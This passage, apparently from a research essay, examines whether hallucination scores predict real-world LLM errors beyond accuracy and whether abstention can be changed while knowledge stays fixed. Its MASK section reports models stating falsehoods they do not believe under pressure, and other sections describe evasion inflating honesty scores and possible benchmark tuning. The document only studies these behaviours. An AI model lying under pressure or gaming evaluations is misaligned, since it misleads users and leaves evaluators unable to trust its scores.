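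A simpler check is to replace the hallucination score with a second accuracy test of the same length and reliability. In the example, this also raises the explained variance from 39% to 44%, so a hallucination score has to raise it above 44%. The table shows how much higher it could go if hallucination were a separate trait that also correlated at 0.7 with the outcome.

| True correlation between hallucination and accuracy | Explained by both scores | Gain over accuracy alone |
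|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (same as a second accuracy test) | 44% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 46% | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 48% | 9 points |
| 0.6 | 53% | 14 points |

Researchers who have a grade for every question don't need a new test to check whether the hallucination score predicts outcomes that accuracy misses. They can predict the outcome from accuracy on half the questions, then add either accuracy or the hallucination score from the other half and see which improves the prediction more.

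This is a fair requirement because benchmark scores predict one another well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for predicting a new model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, and the error falls quickly as more scores are known. If many other scores would also improve the prediction, an improvement from adding a hallucination score isn't evidence of anything special about hallucination.

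Researchers should compare the two gains directly, rather than conclude that they differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that researchers who reason this way can wrongly favour one of two equally good measures more than half the time.

### What ten or twenty models can support

With few models, adding even random numbers to accuracy seems to help predict outcomes. If accuracy explains 39% of the variance in an outcome across ten models, adding a column of random numbers raises that share by an average of 7.6 percentage points on the same ten models. With twenty models, the average rise is 3.4 points.

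This apparent gain disappears on new models, but small samples cause another problem there, because each extra weight also has to be estimated. In the example with one trait, a second score should help slightly. But if the scores are roughly normal and the equations are fitted to ten models, adding the second score increases the average squared error on new models by about 8%. With twenty models, it reduces the error by about 1%, and the break-even point is about 17 models.

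Data from ten models can support little more than accuracy as a predictor, and data from twenty might support one extra score chosen in advance. Testing several scores makes false positives more likely. With five hallucination rates and four outcomes, there are twenty tests, and on average one would be significant at the 5% level by chance if none of the rates had any predictive value.

Each test should leave out a whole family of models. Suppose one developer's models often abstain and also get few complaints, perhaps because its app shows sources. If only one of those models is left out, the equation can be fitted to the pattern in the others and predict the missing one well, even if abstention has nothing to do with complaints about other developers' models. Leaving out the whole family tests whether the pattern holds across developers. Six families allow only six such tests, so the result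 will still be uncertain.

Predicting single answers doesn't solve the shortage of models, because a model's benchmark score is the same for all of its answers. Ten models with 10,000 answers each give 100,000 data points but only ten values of the score. Treating the answers as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Researchers can use individual answers to test a signal that varies from answer to answer, such as a detector score. They can check whether the score predicts which answers users later report, and whether it does so better than answer length or question difficulty. A good result would justify showing users a warning beside the answers the detector flags. It wouldn't show that models with lower benchmark hallucination rates make fewer errors in use.

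### Evidence from use

No published study appears to have measured how much adding a hallucination score to accuracy improves predictions of an outcome in real use for held-out models. Even simpler comparisons are uncommon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Privacy is one obstacle. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so often only the developers have the data.

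OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from June 2026, has the closest design. OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's replies with a new model's, and counts undesired behaviour in the new replies. After release, it counts the same behaviour in real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study covered four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, and the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see its usage data.

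For types of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports more mixed results across all types when the simulation was compared with a simple forecast that the previous model's rate would continue. That forecast is the baseline the simulation has to beat, as accuracy is for a hallucination score.

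OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used simulated conversations to forecast that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but warned that false positives might explain the increase. OpenAI later changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. Because the forecasts came from simulated conversations, they also can't show whether a benchmark hallucination rate would have helped predict fabrication.

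OpenAI's GPT-5 results allow a rough comparison between SimpleQA and prompts like those ChatGPT users send. The last two columns show the relative fall in errors on the ChatGPT-like prompts.

| Change of model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error share | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | 44% → 46% | 52% → 47% | −26% | −44% |
| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 54% → 55% | 46% → 40% | −65% | −78% |

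The SimpleQA scores changed by similar amounts in both rows, but errors on the ChatGPT prompts fell much further in the second. This may be partly because the models could browse the web for those prompts but not for SimpleQA. Browsing can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on long factual answers with browsing switched off.

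In both rows, the model with fewer errors on the ChatGPT prompts has both a lower SimpleQA error share and higher accuracy, so these two comparisons can't show which score better predicts those errors. The error measurements are also noisy, since people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on 75% of the claims they checked.

Errors reported by users are closer to the outcome a hallucination score should ideally predict. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply. A benchmark score could therefore seem to predict errors well or badly depending on whether researchers counted claims or replies.

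These results can't be used to check comparisons between developers. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives GPT-5.5 a conditional hallucination rate of about 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI published no results for Claude on the flagged conversations, so the results don't show whether users would notice that gap.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a count of how often the model repeats the error a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. A new model can avoid its predecessors' known mistakes and make others instead, so researchers should use the count of all errors as the outcome.

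User satisfaction is easier to collect than other outcomes but is a poor substitute for them. On the site LM Arena, people compare models' answers and vote. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these votes a "strong indicator" of a model's ability to avoid hallucinations, which assumes that voters notice false statements. Satisfaction may also vary too little to be worth predicting. A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction among the top three consumer platforms.

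*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes ranking agents by how well their positions on known tasks predict their positions on unfamiliar ones. It argues that rankings based on average scores don't carry over, citing competitions in which the order changed between public and hidden tasks. If that is right, even accuracy may be a weak predictor of performance in deployment. That would leave more for a hallucination score to explain, though the score might not explain it.

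### Diagnosis without a better forecast

Some people would keep a hallucination score that improved no forecast, because it can help developers decide what to fix. Two models might draw the same number of user complaints, one because it knows few facts and the other because it guesses too readily. A forecast of complaints would be the same for both, but they need different fixes. Yona and colleagues similarly distinguish errors a model is unsure about, which it could express as guesses, from "honest mistakes" it is confident about, which only more knowledge can fix.

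Bean and colleagues recommend analysing errors for a related reason: failures on a good benchmark should point to useful research on the property it measures. For example, reporting GPT-5.5's errors both by claim and by reply helped with diagnosis by showing that the model's claims had become more reliable, but its replies contained more of them, which cancelled most of the benefit to users.

This is a good reason to keep a detailed breakdown of errors, and a buyer who knows how much harm a wrong answer does can use the error share directly. But a developer who acts on a wrong diagnosis will waste effort. If the score identifies models that guess too readily, training those models to abstain should reduce their errors in use more than the same training does for models that rarely guess. Developers can test this by training both kinds of model to abstain, without first collecting outcomes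 for dozens of unrelated models.

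## Whether hallucination can be changed while accuracy stays fixed

Accuracy and hallucination may move together across models for reasons unrelated to what happens when a developer changes one of them. Height and vocabulary, for example, rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but teaching children new words doesn't make them taller. Changing a single model and measuring both scores again shows whether one can move without the other, even if they correlated strongly in the sample.

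An experiment of this kind needs a clear idea of what should change and what should stay the same.

### A two-way test

A hallucination score that measures how readily a model guesses, and not how much it knows, should fall when the model guesses less but knows no more. It should also stay the same when the model learns more facts but guesses just as readily on whatever it still doesn't know.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and always gives them. It guesses on a share g of the rest and abstains on the others, and a share p of its guesses are right. Then

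c = k + (1 − k)gp

w = (1 − k)g(1 − p).

Dividing w by 1 − c gives the conditional hallucination rate, and k cancels out:

h = g(1 − p) / (1 − gp).

Here are the results when 5% of guesses are right.

| Model | Accuracy | Error share | Conditional rate | Wrong given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40%, guesses on all the rest | 43% | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Knows 40%, guesses on a fifth of the rest | 40.6% | 11.4% | 19% | 22% |
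| Knows 70%, guesses on a fifth of the rest | 70.3% | 5.7% | 19% | 7.5% |

From the first row to the second, the only change is that the model guesses less. Accuracy falls by 2.4 points because the model loses its few lucky guesses, while all three hallucination rates drop sharply. From the second row to the third, the only change is that the model learns more. The error share halves and wrong given attempted falls by about two thirds, so these two metrics fail the second test, while the conditional rate passes both tests.

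If a score fails the second test, its error share should not be read as a measure of restraint. The failure is not a flaw if the score is meant to count the errors users receive.

### Where real models depart from the example

The example assumes that the model can tell perfectly which answers it knows. Real models can't, so they lose correct answers when they abstain more. When Kalai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, it answered 37% of the questions correctly and abstained on about 33%. When they told it to make its best guess every time, its accuracy rose to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had declined. If 27% of the guesses in the example were right instead of 5%, cutting the guesses to a fifth would lower accuracy by 13 points.

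Yona and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a model that is wrong on 25% of questions when it answers everything. They gave it confidence scores that rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, within the usual range in the studies they reviewed. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% when the scores ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time, and became negligible only at 95% or more.

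Whether the conditional rate passes the second test also depends on which errors learning removes. Suppose the model that knows 40% of the answers is also confidently wrong on another 10% of the questions, and guesses on a fifth of the remaining 50%, its recognised gaps. Its conditional rate is 33%. If it then learns enough to know 70% but keeps all its confident errors, the rate rises to 46%, even though it still guesses on a fifth of its recognised gaps. The rate stays at 33% only if learning removes confident errors and recognised gaps in the same proportion.

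Learning can also change how readily a model guesses. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no knowledge of the language can simply abstain, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The conditional rate therefore separates restraint from knowledge exactly only in the idealised case, though it comes much closer than the error share does.

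### Stating a penalty or a threshold

The easiest way to change how much a model guesses is to change the prompt. Kalai and colleagues did this by stating a scoring rule in each SimpleQA question. The table shows accuracy minus error share without a stated rule and with a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
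| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

All four models did better when they knew the rule, and they abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But they still guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

A model told to abstain below a confidence threshold may abstain more without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, using short factual questions. When told to abstain below 75% confidence, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher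 threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

The models therefore responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. A line that permitted abstention but gave no threshold produced 55% abstention, while two paraphrases of the rule produced 35% and 10%. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

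Moon's results also show how much accuracy the models lost by abstaining. The figures below are averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published coverage and scores at a threshold of 50%. The middle row uses a separate program to select which answers to keep. It prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is correct, uses questions with known answers to convert the reply to a probability, and discards answers below the threshold.

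| Method | Accuracy | Error share | Conditional rate | Wrong given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told never to abstain | 47% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Separate program | 32% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 6% | 1% | 1% | 18% |

The program lowers the conditional rate to 20%, almost the same as in the idealised example, but accuracy falls by 15 points instead of 2.4. The one-line instruction achieves the best conditional rate, but it discards nearly all of the models' correct answers. Both methods change the score, but neither keeps measured accuracy fixed.

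The program's result also somewhat overstates how well it works, because Moon fitted the probabilities on answers to the same set of questions. When Moon fitted them on one dataset and applied them to a harder one, the program did worse than abstaining on every question at a 75% threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found the same sensitivity to wording. Models could decline a multiple-choice question by asking another model for help. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. If they had tested only the first prompt, they would have concluded that Gemma couldn't be made to abstain.

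A fair test of a stated penalty therefore needs a comparison prompt that permits abstention without stating a penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) includes such a comparison in its study of prompts that state the payoffs for answering and abstaining. According to Moon, it found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can change a model's behaviour without instructions in every prompt, but it can also damage what the model knows. Experimenters can check by measuring accuracy twice, once with abstention allowed and once with an instruction to answer every question. The second figure better reflects what the model knows, so it is the one that should stay fixed.

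Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The training used 2,276 questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and taught the model to answer only when a calibrated estimate of its confidence was above the threshold. It also included prompts without a threshold, which the model was taught to always answer. After training, the model's accuracy when told never to abstain was 1.5 points higher than before, so it hadn't lost any knowledge. But at a threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions.

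This clearly shows that abstention can change while knowledge stays fixed, but it works less well as a cure for hallucination. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 75%, it declined about 19 in 20 of the questions that the original model got right with estimated confidence above the threshold.

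A second version trained on four thresholds did better. As the threshold rose from 30% to 50% to 75%, the share of questions it answered fell from 64% to 27% to 5%, though at 75% it still scored no better than a model that always abstains. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, the original model scored worse than always abstaining and the trained one scored better, but this was a single run on 500 questions.

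Moon also describes earlier research in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, either left models insensitive to the stated threshold or made them abstain on everything. These results come from different models and methods, so they don't rule out that training can work.

### Successive versions of one model

The largest change in hallucination rate with little change in accuracy came in February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the successor to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that the conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% to 50%. The new model's accuracy was 53%, which Artificial Analysis calls "comparable" to the earlier model's. Another Artificial Analysis page lists accuracy at 56% for the old model and 55% for the new one.

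If accuracy was 53% for both versions, the error share fell from about 41% to 24%. That would raise accuracy minus error share by 18 points, close to the 17-point rise Artificial Analysis reports. Chance can't explain the change, because the conditional rate covers more than 2,500 questions per model and has a standard error of about one point.

The new version is direct evidence that a hallucination score can improve without accuracy improving. It is weaker evidence about what improved. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Google disclosed few details about the new version and kept its size, architecture and training methods secret. Google may have taught the model to recognise gaps in its knowledge, or simply to decline more questions of this type.

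The new version declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from about 44% to 31%. Declining questions at random would have left that share unchanged, because it would have removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

Google could also have tuned the model to the benchmark, which had been public since November 2025. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published and unpublished questions in the revised version of AA-Omniscience. The scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so developers in general don't seem to have gained much from memorising the published questions. But this comparison can't detect training for the benchmark's format, because the unpublished questions share it.

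There is less evidence for the second test, in which a model learns more and its conditional rate stays the same. o3 and o4-mini differ by 30 points in SimpleQA accuracy and by only one point in conditional rate, but that is because both hardly ever abstain. A better experiment would take a model that abstains on about half of the questions it can't answer, teach it the answers to a random subset of them, and check whether it still abstains on about half of the rest.

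### Questions no model can know

Another way to hold knowledge constant is to ask questions whose answers the model can't have learned. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented companies, stars, landmarks and other subjects, and wrote 200 questions for each of 15 relations. For example, they asked for the chief executive of "Dalete Systems". The right response is always to decline, so accuracy is zero and the conditional rate is the share of questions the model answers.

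Four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters often invented answers, and how often depended on the relation. Lu and colleagues measured how well one simple formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The formula worked well for the country of a landmark and less well for the head of a company. The models tended to invent answers more often for relations where the formula worked better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 relations.

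Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula lets a model produce a plausible country for a landmark it has never encountered. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this directly, which would require changing the representations inside the model. But the differences between relations can't come from differences in knowledge, since the models knew none of the answers. (A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata found no clash with a real name for 2,995 of the 3,000 questions.)

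This result also complicates the second test. Suppose a model guesses more readily on some kinds of question than others. If it learns the names of many company heads, questions about landmarks will make up a larger share of those it still can't answer. Its conditional rate could then rise even if it guessed as often as before on each kind. Experimenters can avoid this by comparing the rate within each kind of question.

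*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* uses a similar design for documents. Some of its questions ask for a value that the supplied document doesn't contain, so any value the model gives is invented, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

### Errors made despite knowing the answer

The wrong answers discussed so far come from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a second kind, in which the model gives a wrong answer despite having the right one stored in its parameters. They found these errors were common across models and datasets, and that telling the two kinds apart helped reduce hallucinations.

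Correcting errors of this second kind should raise accuracy. Suppose the model that knows 40% and guesses on a fifth of the rest also gives wrong answers to a tenth of the questions it knows. Its accuracy is 36.6% and its conditional rate is 24%. Correcting the errors on questions it knows raises accuracy to 40.6% and lowers the conditional rate to 19%, although the model has learned nothing. An experimenter who required constant accuracy would wrongly dismiss this reduction in hallucination as a gain in knowledge.

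The model's knowledge has to stay constant, and measuring it takes more than one question per fact. Simhi and colleagues also found that different models hallucinate on different examples, so one list of "known" questions won't work for every model.

Abstention would be a poor remedy for these errors, since the model could have given the right answer. It can also be hard to apply. Yona and colleagues cite later research, including work by Simhi and others, which found that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. A rule that discards low-confidence answers would not remove those errors.

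### MASK and lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark is the most developed attempt to separate a model's statements from its knowledge. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each about a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example includes a "pressure prompt", such as a request to write for an organisation that wants a different figure.

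Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times, without pressure, to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. People labelled every step by hand for 150 examples, and their verdicts on whether the model lied matched the automatic method's 86.4% of the time.

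Larger models, measured by training compute, tended to have more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. The best models were right on more than 70% of the facts when asked neutrally, yet none was openly honest under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Among the models the paper lists, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

Ren and colleagues also tried to change honesty directly. They added an honesty instruction to the pressure prompts given to two Llama 2 models, and the honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Accuracy was measured on the neutral questions, which didn't contain the instruction, so the instruction can't have changed it. A second method trained the models' internal representations to be more like those produced by honest prompts, and raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

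None of this shows that hallucination can be separated from accuracy, because lying is a different property from hallucination. MASK counts a model as honest when it repeats its own false belief.

The two also seem to respond differently to training. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations. They argue that this is because a model can't report an error it can't detect. MASK is therefore useful here as a template for a hallucination test, which could likewise establish the model's knowledge first and only then examine how it answers.

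### Whether the intervention changed the right thing

Abstention prompts lower hallucination scores, but they may do so only by making the model less likely to answer. A score meant to measure how readily the model guesses should detect that change. Showing that a score measures how well the model recognises what it doesn't know also requires evidence that the model declines mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

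A model can lower its conditional rate just by declining at random. If the model that always answers and gets 43% right skips a random half of the questions, its conditional rate falls from 100% to 36%, but its accuracy halves and 57% of its attempted answers are still wrong. Moon's models declined more selectively. Under the one-line instruction, wrong answers fell from 53% to 18% of attempts, so the models mostly kept answers that were right, though they kept far too few.

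A model that declines the right questions may have learned which questions are hard for models in general, rather than which ones it can't answer itself. Moon tested this by training a second copy of OLMo 3 on confidence estimates from a different model. The copy trained on OLMo's own estimates was no better at choosing which questions to answer, so Moon concluded that it had learned to recognise difficulty and not the limits of its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B did choose slightly better when trained on its own estimates. Either skill is enough for a user who only wants fewer errors, but a claim about self-awareness requires evidence that the model recognises its own limits.

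The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions that the trained OLMo model answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. An evaluator who asked for short answers would have seen almost no effect from the training. Experimenters should therefore repeat the measurement with instructions unrelated to abstention.

The grader can also make hallucination appear to change. Moon compared two ways of counting abstentions: having a language model judge the whole reply, and searching the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one model, the language-model judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search counted 1%. If training only taught such a model to open with "I abstain" when it would otherwise have hedged later in the reply, the phrase search would show a large fall in hallucination. On a random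 sample of 240 replies, the language-model judge agreed with human-checked labels 97% of the time and the phrase search 84%.

An intervention can also improve a score in a way its designers didn't intend. MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that learns to evade questions scores better without telling the truth more often. Ren and colleagues record evasion separately, so readers can check for this. Readers can do the same with a hallucination benchmark if its published results include the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers before and after the change, along with accuracy when the model has to answer every question.
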